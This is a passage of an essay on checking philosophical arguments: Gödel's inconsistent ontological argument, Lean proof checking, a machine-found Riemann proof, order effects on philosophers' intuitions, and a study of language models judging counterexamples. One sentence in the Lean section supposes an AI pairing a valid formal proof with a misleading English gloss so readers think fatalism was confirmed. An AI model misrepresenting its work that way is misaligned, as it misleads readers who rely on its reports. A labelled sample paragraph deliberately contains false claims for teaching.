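A second reader is therefore most useful if they learned the subject somewhere else. Hume's mathematician was right to gain more confidence from his friends' approval than from rechecking his own proof.

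These figures give the chance that every judgment is correct, but wrongly rejecting a good step is much less dangerous than wrongly accepting a bad one, because the reader will normally look again at a step they have rejected. If a reader catches 99% of bad steps, they have a 99% chance of catching the only bad step in an argument, even if it also has a hundred good ones. The main danger is that the bad step is hard to spot. An author who checks their work removes the obvious mistakes, so the ones that are left are more likely to look right, and no reader should expect to catch 99% of those.

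Most philosophical arguments also have far fewer than a hundred steps. A reader who judges each step correctly 99% of the time will judge all six steps of a typical numbered argument correctly 94% of the time. Papers also often give several separate reasons for the same conclusion, so the conclusion may still be supported if one of them fails. Charles Sanders Peirce recommended relying on many reasons in 1868, writing that philosophical reasoning should be like a cable of many slender fibers instead of a chain.

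Hume also argued that once we find a judgment is only probable, we should allow for mistakes in that estimate, then for mistakes in the allowance, and so on until no belief is left. This doesn't follow, because a reader who thinks they are right 99% of the time may actually be right 98.5% or 99.5% of the time, and doubt about which it is need not lower the average. Hume himself thought that nobody could reason this way for long. But his first step, that the judgment is only probable, still holds, and it is enough to show that following a proof does not make a reader certain of it.

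Tyler Burge, in "Content Preservation" (1993), answered a different worry about long proofs. If readers have to rely on memory, their knowledge of the conclusion might seem to rest partly on a claim about how good their memory is, and that claim would not be a priori. Burge replied that memory normally doesn't supply a premise. It keeps earlier results available, along with whatever justification the reader had for them. If memory did supply a premise, almost no reasoning would be a priori, because even a short inference takes time and so relies on memory.

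This supports the no-outside-information claim, since a reader working through a long argument may be relying only on reflection, but it doesn't make the reflection any more accurate. Burge was explaining what kind of justification the reader has, and Hume was asking how much confidence they should have. Readers can learn how often they make mistakes only from their past record, which isn't in the text.

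### The flaw in Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from concepts and definitions alone. In spring 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel met Dana Scott at Princeton and showed him notes for one. Gödel asked him to keep it confidential, but Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar. Scott is still embarrassed about doing so, according to *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025). The proof became famous, and philosophers have written a great deal about it.

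Gödel's argument is about "positive" properties, a term he left undefined. A Godlike being has all of them. The flaw involves only two definitions and three axioms (starting assumptions). One property entails another if, necessarily, anything that has the first also has the second.

- Definition of essence: a property is an essence of a thing if it entails every property that the thing has.
- Definition of necessary existence: a thing necessarily exists if, for each of its essences, it is necessary that something has that essence.
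- For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- Whatever a positive property entails is also positive.
- Necessary existence is a positive property.

The definition of essence doesn't require a thing to have its own essence. This omission has serious consequences, even though it looks like one that anyone would fill in without thinking.

1. Consider the property of not being identical to oneself. Nothing could have it, so it entails every property. In the same way, a teacher who has no students can truthfully report that all of them passed.
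2. By Gödel's definition, this impossible property is therefore an essence of everything, including Socrates and any Godlike being.
3. A thing necessarily exists only if something must have each of its essences. Nothing could have this one, so nothing could have necessary existence.
4. Necessary existence is therefore an impossible property too, and it also entails every property.
5. But necessary existence is positive, so every property it entails is positive. That means all properties, including the negation of each one, and the first axiom forbids this.

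The axioms contradict each other. Scott's version adds that a thing must have its essence, which stops the reasoning at step 2. Scott didn't know about the contradiction. He found the clause natural, and Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel-Paleo say he added it for cosmetic reasons. Gödel's earlier notes contain the same clause, and nobody knows whether he meant to leave it out in 1970.

According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, the manuscript appeared in the early 1970s and nobody noticed the inconsistency until 2013, when Leo-II found it. Leo-II is an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of whatever statement it receives. Benzmüller (2022) explains in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* that he and his colleagues also used Nitpick, a program that looks for a model, which is a small imaginary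 world in which all the axioms are true. Nitpick found a model for Scott's version but not for the version without Scott's clause, so they asked Leo-II to derive a contradiction, and it did. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, add that Leo-II hit on the property of not being identical to oneself by blind guessing. The researchers then needed a lot of time to understand the proof and turn it into something like the five steps above.

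Robert Adams came close to finding the inconsistency. He noticed that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, and that unwelcome conclusions followed, but he didn't point out that the axioms were inconsistent. On a mailing list in 2022, the mathematician Timothy Chow called the flaw a minor, fixable bug that people had known about earlier. Benzmüller (2022), in *Odifreddi*, replied that as far as he knew, nobody had reported the inconsistency before Leo-II. Chow (2022), in the same thread, agreed that this discovery was new, and explained that he had meant only that people knew the argument had a problem as literally stated, and how to repair it. Scott's version was also in circulation, so some readers who missed the inconsistency probably never looked hard at the faulty version.

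Still, a contradiction with such a short proof went unreported for about forty years in a famous text by a great logician. Readers needed no outside facts to find it, which is some evidence that thought alone can be enough to check an argument. The long delay is much stronger evidence that careful people can think about an argument for years without finding its flaw.

Looking for a bad step would not have revealed the problem, either. Contradictory premises entail every statement, so Gödel's conclusion does follow from his original axioms, and so does its denial. His original argument is therefore valid but gives no reason to believe its conclusion. A reader judging an argument also has to check whether its premises could all be true together.

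Scott's version passes that test, and provers have confirmed that it is valid. But its axioms also imply, as the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had already noticed, that whatever is true is necessarily true. Logicians call this modal collapse. Kirchner and colleagues observe that it might be taken to mean that everything is determined and nobody has free will. Many people would see this as a reason to reject an axiom, though Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably welcomed it. C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting have each changed the argument to avoid the collapse, and provers have confirmed that their versions work.

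### What a proof checker certifies

Leo-II searches for proofs. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks proofs that a person or an AI has written. The free-will argument takes one line:

`example (D F : Prop) (h1 : D → ¬F) (h2 : D) : ¬F := h1 h2`

D stands for "events before our births settle every choice we make" and F for "we sometimes choose freely". The labels h1 and h2 mark the premises, and ¬F is the conclusion. The last part, `h1 h2`, is the proof, which applies the first premise to the second. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, accepts the line because the proof follows its rules. If the premises were swapped as in the Paris argument, the kernel would reject any proof.

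Lean has no information about what D and F stand for. They could just as well mean "it is Tuesday" and "the shop is open". When a proof assistant accepts a proof, it has checked that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions by the rules of the system. People still have to judge whether the formulas express what the author meant and whether the assumptions are true.

Mathematicians have run into the first of these problems. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. Buzzard also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state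 the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume the code covered the main theorem.

Checking the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra. The definitions needed to state the theorem take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

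Mathematicians have Mathlib, a shared library of definitions that experts have examined, but philosophers have no comparable agreement about how to define "free" or "could have done otherwise". Anyone who puts the argument about Ann into Lean must choose between □(T → G) and T → □G, and having to choose exposes the fallacy before Lean checks anything. This is probably the main benefit of formalizing a philosophical argument. But an AI could choose the second formula, obtain a valid proof, and put the English sentence beside it. Readers who took the sentence in its harmless sense would then think that Lean had confirmed fatalism.

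The Gödel case involves a similar choice. Benzmüller and Scott found that they could also remove the contradiction by reading "entails" so that an impossible property doesn't automatically entail everything. So whether the manuscript is inconsistent depends partly on how one translates a single symbol.

As for the truth of the axioms, Benzmüller and Scott also replaced Gödel's assumptions about positive properties with the same assumptions about negative ones. The computer confirmed that these assumptions imply that an evil being necessarily exists. This being is formally identical to Gödel's God because the proof never uses the meaning of "positive".

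We can use computers to learn quite a lot about premises without learning whether they are true. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, lists three things a prover can check: which axioms an argument uses, whether they are consistent, and whether they force modal collapse. He translated thirty files about the argument into Lean, which can list the assumptions behind each theorem. Scott's conclusion, for example, turned out not to need the full logic of necessity that people usually assume for it. Kirchner and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a prover showed that one of the three premises in a reconstruction of Anselm's ontological argument was enough for the conclusion, so refuting either of the other two would not have undermined the argument.

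A failed search for a proof is harder to interpret, because the conclusion may still follow, just as an argument may be invalid even though a reader has found no counterexample. Benzmüller also gave the steps of these arguments to six automated provers. Together they proved 232 of 294 known theorems within a minute each. The other 62 also follow, but none of the programs could prove them in that time.

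### A proof that nobody has read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, released without a paper. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At one line a second for eight hours a day, reading the code would take about 590 days. To have a 50% chance of judging every line correctly, a reader would need an error rate of about one line in 25 million.

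The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
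- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

The last check guards against mistakes in Lean itself. Buzzard mentions a bug that had affected Lean's reliability. Programs written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share a mistake, just as a second reader is unlikely to repeat the first reader's. Two of the checkers have also been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Rubinstein (2026) ran further checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

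So mathematicians know that the proof is correct, though nobody has followed every line. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but the draft of November 22 still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove. On November 25, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a far shorter version of the Lean proof, but it is still about 76,000 lines long.

Thomas Tymoczko anticipated much of this in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979). Three years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. They used a computer to go through well over a thousand cases, which no human could realistically check by hand. Tymoczko held that an ordinary proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over from beginning to end. This one wasn't,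 so he concluded that people knew the theorem partly through experience, much as they know the result of an experiment.

Tymoczko compared the situation to a story about Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, but later says that some proofs are too long to write out and that he has checked them himself. The others begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, though he agreed that we have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians had to trust Simon.

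Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability affects only how we find out that we have a proof, not whether it is one. That seems right, but it doesn't refute Tymoczko's main point, which is about knowledge. Burge later argued that even someone who relies on a computer's proof can know the result a priori. Whether or not we call this knowledge a priori, that person hasn't seen why the theorem is true.

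The Riemann proof differs from Simon's in that mathematicians accepted it because it passed checkers, not because Claude had produced it. Those checkers would have rejected a bad proof from anyone, and they are far smaller and better understood than a language model. The checkers, rather than people's understanding of the argument, made the source almost irrelevant. For the formal steps of an argument, mechanical checking can therefore do what understanding is supposed to do according to the source-irrelevance claim.

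The result also shows that people can verify something they don't yet understand. Mathematicians can put up with this for a while because they badly wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true. It would be much less satisfying to learn from a computer that an argument against free will is valid but have no idea how the argument works.

### Lean in Pensatura

Formal checking used to require rare skills. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) writes that mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers in Lean, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Philosophers could presumably get similar help with any argument they can state precisely enough.

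Pensatura, the prototype that Clay and Ontiveros are building, uses Lean to check arguments in formal notation. If Lean accepts an argument, a critic no longer has reason to doubt that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises. The critic can still deny a premise or object that the formulas misrepresent the argument in English.

Lean can't help much with premises that only make a conclusion likely. It could check a calculation of probabilities, but someone has to decide which probabilities to put in.

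In Clay's example, an AI research system has helped to write the tests that its own laboratory judges it by, and the laboratory has to decide how much authority the system should have. How much a good score counts depends on how the tests were built, and what the laboratory may do with that evidence depends on further arguments about risk, responsibility and delegation. Someone could write much of this reasoning in Lean and confirm that every step was valid. The laboratory would still have to decide whether to accept premises such as "it is permissible to delegate a decision to a system that has passed these tests".

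## Judging premises by intuition and counterexample

The first premise of the free-will argument is that we never choose freely if events before our births settle our choices. Lean can't show whether this premise is true, and an experiment probably can't either, so philosophers usually test such premises by imagining cases.

### The method of cases

Plato's *Republic* contains an early example. An old man named Cephalus suggests, more or less, that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates asks about someone who borrows a weapon from a friend. The friend later goes mad and demands it back. Socrates argues roughly as follows:

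1. If it is always just to pay back what one owes, then it is just to return the weapon.
2. It is not just to return the weapon.
3. Therefore, it is not always just to pay back what one owes.

A definition of justice is supposed to fit every possible case, so this case can refute it even if it never happened. The argument is valid, and few people would dispute line 1, so whether the argument is sound depends almost entirely on line 2. Socrates doesn't argue for line 2 but says that everyone would agree with it. Philosophers often call a judgment like this an intuition, though they disagree about what intuitions are and how they could justify a belief.

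Someone who likes Cephalus's definition could repair it by saying that justice is paying back what one owes unless this would put someone in danger. But a man who owes money to a mountaineer should presumably still pay, even if the mountaineer will spend it on a risky climb, so the repair doesn't work either. A defender could also reject the verdict in the original case and say that returning the weapon is just but unwise. Or they could question how the case is described, since perhaps nobody owes a madman his weapon until he recovers.

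Any of these replies might be right, and there is no rule for choosing between them. A reader who always repairs the definition will end up with a long list of exceptions, but always rejecting the verdict would let them defend any definition.

Readers can test the premises of an AI-written argument in the same way. But the text often supplies the cases too, so the AI has chosen which cases to describe, how to word them and which to put first.

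### How the order of cases affects philosophers

The best-known cases in recent ethics involve a runaway boxcar heading toward five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into its path, which will kill him. Many people think it is acceptable to flip the switch but not to push the man. According to the doctrine of double effect, this is because harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. An author can use the two cases to support this doctrine, then use the doctrine as a premise in an argument about war or medicine.

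Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether people's verdicts depend on which case they read first. The respondents were professional philosophers, academics in other subjects, and people outside universities. They rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The table shows how many people gave both actions the same rating.

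| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to judge flipping the switch more harshly, to be consistent. But people who have just approved of flipping the switch don't usually go on to approve of pushing the man. The gap between philosophers who read the cases in different orders is 19 percentage points. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least about a fifth of philosophers would have answered differently had they read the cases in the other order, though the order may not have affected the rest.

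Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar effects with other pairs of cases. In one pair, a drunk driver hits either a tree or a girl. In another, someone either snatches a life vest from a drowning person or fails to offer one.

At the end, when all the philosophers had read the same cases, the researchers asked them whether it is worse to use a person's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of those who had read Switch first said yes, against 46% of those who had read Push first. The share was 70% when the drunk-driver cases were also in an order that favored treating similar cases differently, and 28% when both pairs were in the opposite order. Schwitzgebel concluded that some philosophers had picked a principle to fit verdicts they had reached for other reasons.

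Jeremy Pierce objected in the comments that some philosophers think we should get our principles from our judgments about cases, so these respondents may have been using the right method. This defense is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone whose judgments depend on the order of the cases, because their principle will too. Another commenter, Sam Rickless, pointed out that flipping the switch diverts an existing threat, while pushing the man does not, so someone could treat the two cases differently without accepting the doctrine of the double effect. Schwitzgebel replied that this makes it even more surprising that support for the doctrine changed with the order.

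The two researchers then looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of the respondents to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This half took about twice as long as the other half. Some respondents read Drop instead of Push. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path.

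Among all respondents, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did so when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. The researchers found no sign that order affected philosophers less than other academics, or that reflection reduced the effect. A fifth of the philosophers claimed expertise on these issues, and two fifths said they already had a stable opinion, but order affected neither group any less. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same in one order and 56% in the other. That change is larger than the one among the remaining philosophers, but the difference may be due to chance.

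The wording of a case had an even larger effect. Some respondents read about a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. One program would save 200 of them, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other respondents read the same options described by how many people would die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the text mentioned deaths, but only 32% did when it mentioned people saved. This suggests that nearly half of them would have chosen differently with the other wording.

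David Mandel has suggested that such answers could be rational if people take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second case each person read, but answers to the second case were closer to an even split.

The 2015 study did not confirm the earlier result about principles. Support for the doctrine of the double effect was 59% among philosophers who read Switch first and 62% among the others. So there is good evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts about these cases, but much weaker evidence that it affects which principles they accept. The main result surprised the researchers, who still suspected that some philosophers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous, know these cases too well for the order to matter. But they had found no evidence of expertise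 at that level.

Both studies used cases that pull people toward conflicting verdicts, so we shouldn't assume that every verdict is this unstable. Jennifer Wright reported in 2010 that order affected people's verdicts about some disputed cases of knowledge but not about clear ones, and that people were more confident about the clear ones. Verdicts about Gettier cases, such as the one about the stopped clock, have also been fairly stable. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students of East Asian and Western descent gave different verdicts about one such case, but later studies failed to find this difference. In 2017 Edouard Machery and colleagues found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States all tended to say that the person in some Gettier cases lacks knowledge.

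### Where philosophers disagree

Philosophers also disagree about famous cases they have had years to think about. David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 completed it. The table shows how many accepted or leaned toward each answer, leaving out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough to answer.

| Question | Answers |
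|---|---|
| Should one flip the switch? | Yes 63%, no 13%, other 23% |
| Should one push the man? | Yes 22%, no 56%, other 22% |
| Newcomb's problem | One box 31%, two boxes 39%, other 30% |
| Does a person survive a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter? | Yes 35%, no 40%, other 25% |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59%, libertarianism 19%, no free will 11%, other 11% |
| What is knowledge? | Justified true belief 24%, another analysis 32%, no analysis 31%, other 14% |

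Almost six in ten of these philosophers are compatibilists, who reject the first premise of the free-will argument because they think we could choose freely even if earlier events settled our choices. Libertarians about free will accept that premise but reject the second, because they think we do choose freely. An AI that presented the first premise as obvious would be siding with a large and respectable minority of philosophers.

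Gettier cases are often cited as the most successful counterexamples in modern philosophy, yet almost a quarter of respondents accept or lean toward the definition of knowledge that those cases are supposed to refute.

These figures alone don't show how reliable philosophers are, because we don't know which answers are right. But if either answer to Newcomb's problem is correct, at least three in ten respondents leaned toward the wrong one. They hadn't been rushed, and most had probably known about the problem for years.

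Opinions also seem to be stable. Among people who answered both this survey and the 2009 one, most answers gained or lost less than two percentage points of support relative to the alternatives. One of the largest changes was about six points toward leaving the switch alone. These are overall changes, so individual changes in opposite directions may have canceled out. A stable opinion can also be wrong, and a philosopher could give the same wrong answer to Newcomb's problem for a decade.

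### The Counterexample Game

Language models can also propose counterexamples. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tests how well they do this, using a game that philosophy graduate students play for fun. One player defines a concept, another looks for a counterexample, and the first then repairs the definition.

The philosopher Daniel Drucker wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, neighbor, lying and forgiving. For example, he defined a friend as a person you like who also likes you. A model then described a realistic case that the definition wrongly included or wrongly left out. Another copy of the model, or a different model, revised the definition, and the process started again. The instructions for revisions ruled out changing the subject, making the definition trivial, or just listing exceptions.

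In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds, six times for each concept, for a total of 1,200 rounds. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random in 120 chains of 50 rounds each, for a total of 6,000 rounds.

To check whether the counterexamples were good, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students each judged the same 60. These came from early rounds in which Opus had played against itself, and the judges didn't know which round each one came from. The human judges accepted 32% of them on average, while Opus accepted 60%.

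Five people each judged 60 counterexamples, which gives 300 human judgments to compare with Opus's. The person and Opus disagreed in 108 cases. In 96 of these, the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted, and in the other 12 the person accepted one that Opus rejected. The rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

| | Person accepted | Person rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 |
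| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 |

The human judges rejected slightly more than half of the counterexamples that Opus accepted, and agreed with 90% of its rejections. Opus's rejections were therefore much more informative than its acceptances. But Opus was judging its own counterexamples, and it might have been stricter with someone else's.

The people didn't agree with each other very well either. Any two of them gave the same verdict on between 57% and 78% of the counterexamples. Even this makes them look more alike than they were, because two people who reject most counterexamples will often agree by chance. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

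κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The two people who agreed on 78% of the counterexamples had a kappa of 0.34, because they would have agreed on about two thirds of them by chance. Across all ten pairs of people, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, which is mostly no better than fair. Between Opus and each person, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.46. Opus agreed with the people about which counterexamples were better roughly as well as they agreed with each other, but it judged the counterexamples much too leniently.

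Some cases were clear. One definition was that a game is an activity done for fun. Everyone, including Opus, accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional who doesn't enjoy playing poker. Another definition was that neighbors live close to each other. Everyone rejected the counterexample of a rural family whose nearest neighbor is two miles away, because two miles can be close in the countryside.

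Opus counted children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a game, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five people said it wasn't one. The people also disagreed about whether a mother accuses her child by saying "You left the milk out again." Opus usually quoted parts of the definition and gave detailed reasons, while the people often wrote just a few words, such as "seems totally fine", so a reader could easily mistake the longer explanation for the better judgment.

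More rounds didn't help much. In the 50-round chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus rated the definitions slightly more accurate after two rounds, but they didn't improve after that. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%. Since Opus was more generous than the people, the true figures are probably lower. Letting the models see the earlier rounds made almost no difference.

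This should make readers cautious when an AI reports that it can't find any more counterexamples to a premise. In the game, good counterexamples became rare even though the definitions had stopped getting better. The models seem to have run out of good objections before they reached a good definition. We don't know whether people would do better over 50 rounds, because Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask anyone to try. Human philosophers improve their definitions, but it often takes them decades.

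All these models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the game with today's much stronger models. The stronger models may well do better. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tested how well models judge philosophical arguments, and newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company.

### What the dispute over intuitions means for readers

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery concludes from experiments on people's verdicts that the method of cases, as philosophers now use it, is unreliable. He blames the kind of cases philosophers like, which tend to be strange, to separate features that normally go together, and to include vivid but irrelevant details. Pushing a man to his death, for instance, normally does more harm than good, but in Push it saves four lives on balance. Machery thinks we should suspend judgment about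 such cases. He has no similar objection to everyday judgments about who knows what or who did wrong.

If Machery is right, a reader shouldn't accept or reject an AI's premise because of a bizarre thought experiment. Plato's example of the weapon is much less of a problem, since people do have to decide whether to return dangerous things to friends who aren't in a fit state to have them.

Jonathan Weinberg (not the Justin Weinberg who edits Daily Nous) raised a related worry in a 2007 paper. He argued that we can trust a fallible source of evidence if we can notice and correct its mistakes. Someone who doubts a thermometer can put it in boiling water or compare it with another one, but philosophers have far fewer ways to test a verdict about an imaginary case. On this view, a reader who feels sure of a verdict still needs some way to find out if it is wrong.

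Giving two people the same cases in different orders is better than having one reader repeat them in the opposite order, because that reader has already seen them once. If the two people disagree, the order may be responsible. But two people often disagree anyway, so it would take quite a few readers to be confident.

Williamson doubts that there is any special faculty of intuition. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, he argues that people judge imaginary cases with the same ability they use to judge that they would have missed the train if the bus had been late. Someone who rejects all judgments about imaginary cases would therefore have to reject a lot of common sense too.

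In a 2011 paper, he also argued that mistakes by untrained people don't show that philosophers make the same ones. Training helps people in other professions, so he thought the critics had to show that it doesn't help philosophers. Most philosophers would probably be sympathetic. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it.

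Critics have since tried to meet Williamson's demand. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) pointed out that the appeal to expertise requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better. They found that philosophers' moral verdicts, like other people's, depended on whether they were judging their own conduct or someone else's. The effect was about as large as in other people but went in the opposite direction, so the philosophers' intuitions were different but no better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) suggests that the appeal to expertise may only have delayed the challenge, because it is fairly easy to run the same experiments on philosophers. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists for five biases and found that they had some of them, though in some cases they did slightly better than laypeople.

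Weinberg and three colleagues gave a possible explanation in 2010. Chess players improve partly because they find out when they have lost, but philosophers rarely find out that a verdict was wrong.

Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, replies that philosophers are experts at considering a case in its theoretical context and alongside related cases, so we shouldn't expect them to do better on isolated ones. He also thinks the skeptics underestimate how much philosophers correct their first verdicts. This is a good point about philosophy as a whole, where people argue about a case for years, but it is less reassuring for a single reader with a new paper. The respondents in the 2015 study who had to think about different versions of each case were still affected by the order of the cases, although 15 seconds is a short time for that kind of reflection.

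Williamson seems right that we need such verdicts, but his critics have the better evidence on expertise. If an AI's premise conflicts with a clear verdict about an ordinary case, a reader has a good reason to reject it. If the premise depends on a subtle contrast between two unusual cases, even a trained reader should put little weight on their intuition about it.

Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch think this debate rests on a mistake. In *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012), Cappelen examines famous thought experiments and finds that philosophers generally give reasons for their verdicts or start from claims that everyone in the discussion already accepts. He finds little sign that they treat intuitions as evidence. Deutsch argues in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015) that Gettier gave a reason for his verdict beyond the cases seeming right, which is that the person's belief is true because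 of facts the person doesn't know about. Deutsch thinks readers should evaluate this explanation. If so, it hardly matters how many people share the verdict or whether it changes with the order in which they read the cases.

This advice is convenient for someone reading AI-written philosophy. They can set aside their first reaction to a case and look at the reasons the text gives for its verdict, or ask the model for reasons if the text gives none. Drucker and Mahowald's results suggest that this won't be enough by itself, because Opus gave detailed reasons for accepting counterexamples that most of the people rejected. The reasons also have premises that the reader still has to judge. Gettier's explanation, for example, assumes that a belief isn't knowledge if it is true only by luck.

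Cappelen would say that an argument can start from what everyone in the discussion already accepts, without any appeal to intuition. That fits the *Republic* quite well, since Socrates says that everyone would agree about the weapon, and Cephalus does agree. It doesn't help with the free-will argument, because the people in that discussion don't agree about its first premise.

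## Factual claims inside philosophical arguments

Socrates and Cephalus could discuss justice without looking anything up, but most philosophy papers contain claims that readers can't check that way. Here is a made-up paragraph of the kind a language model might write about free will, with the sentences numbered:

1. Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and to report when they first felt the urge.
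2. Brain activity began to build up about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people felt the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it.
3. The brain was therefore preparing the movement for about 350 milliseconds before anyone felt the urge to make it.
4. When people call an action free, they mean that a conscious decision set it in motion.
5. A decision can't set in motion something that is already under way.
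6. So these movements were not free.
7. As Schopenhauer wrote, "A man can do what he wants, but not want what he wants."
8. Most philosophers now hold that free will is an illusion.
9. But nobody has noticed that this result undermines praise as well as blame.

| Sentence | Check needed | What a reader would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source | Read Libet's 1983 paper |
| 2 | Source and data | Find the figures in the paper, then see whether later experiments agree |
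| 3 | Calculation and data | Subtract 200 from 550, then find out whether the activity is preparation |
| 4 | Data | Find out how people use the word "free" |
| 5 | Thought | Try to imagine an exception |
| 6 | Thought | Test whether it follows |
| 7 | Source | Look for the sentence in Schopenhauer |
| 8 | Data | Look for a survey of philosophers |
| 9 | Source | Search the literature |

A reader who has only the text can check sentences 5 and 6 and the subtraction in sentence 3, but nothing else. Those checks are enough to find one fault. Feeling an urge is not the same as deciding, so sentence 6 follows only if nobody decided to move before feeling the urge.

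A reader can't find the other faults just by thinking. The line in sentence 7 is usually traced to Einstein's paraphrase of Schopenhauer, who wrote that you can do what you will, but at any given moment you can will only one definite thing. Sentence 8 is false, since only 11% of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey favored that view. Sentence 9 is also false. Susan Wolf, for instance, argued in 1980 that determinism can threaten blame without threatening praise.

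The word "preparing" adds a factual claim to the simple arithmetic in sentence 3. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the build-up comes from random fluctuations in brain activity. People tend to move when a fluctuation is high, so averaging many recordings backward from the movement produces what looks like a steady rise. If that is right, the brain may not have been preparing anything 550 milliseconds before the movement.

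### Kinds of hidden fact

Some philosophical arguments depend on a scientific premise. Presentism is the view that only the present exists, and a well-known argument against it goes roughly like this:

1. If presentism is true, which events are present doesn't depend on how anyone is moving.
2. Which distant events are present does depend on how people are moving.
3. Therefore, presentism is false.

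The second premise comes from Einstein's special theory of relativity. Suppose one person sits on a bench while another walks past at 1.5 meters a second toward the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away. According to the theory, they differ by about four and a half days over which events in Andromeda are happening now. The difference is *vd*/*c*², where *v* is the walking speed, *d* the distance and *c* the speed of light. People thought about time for more than two thousand years without suspecting this. A presentist can reply that one person's "now" is the correct one, though no experiment could show whose. Whether that reply works is partly a philosophical question, but nobody could raise it without the physics.

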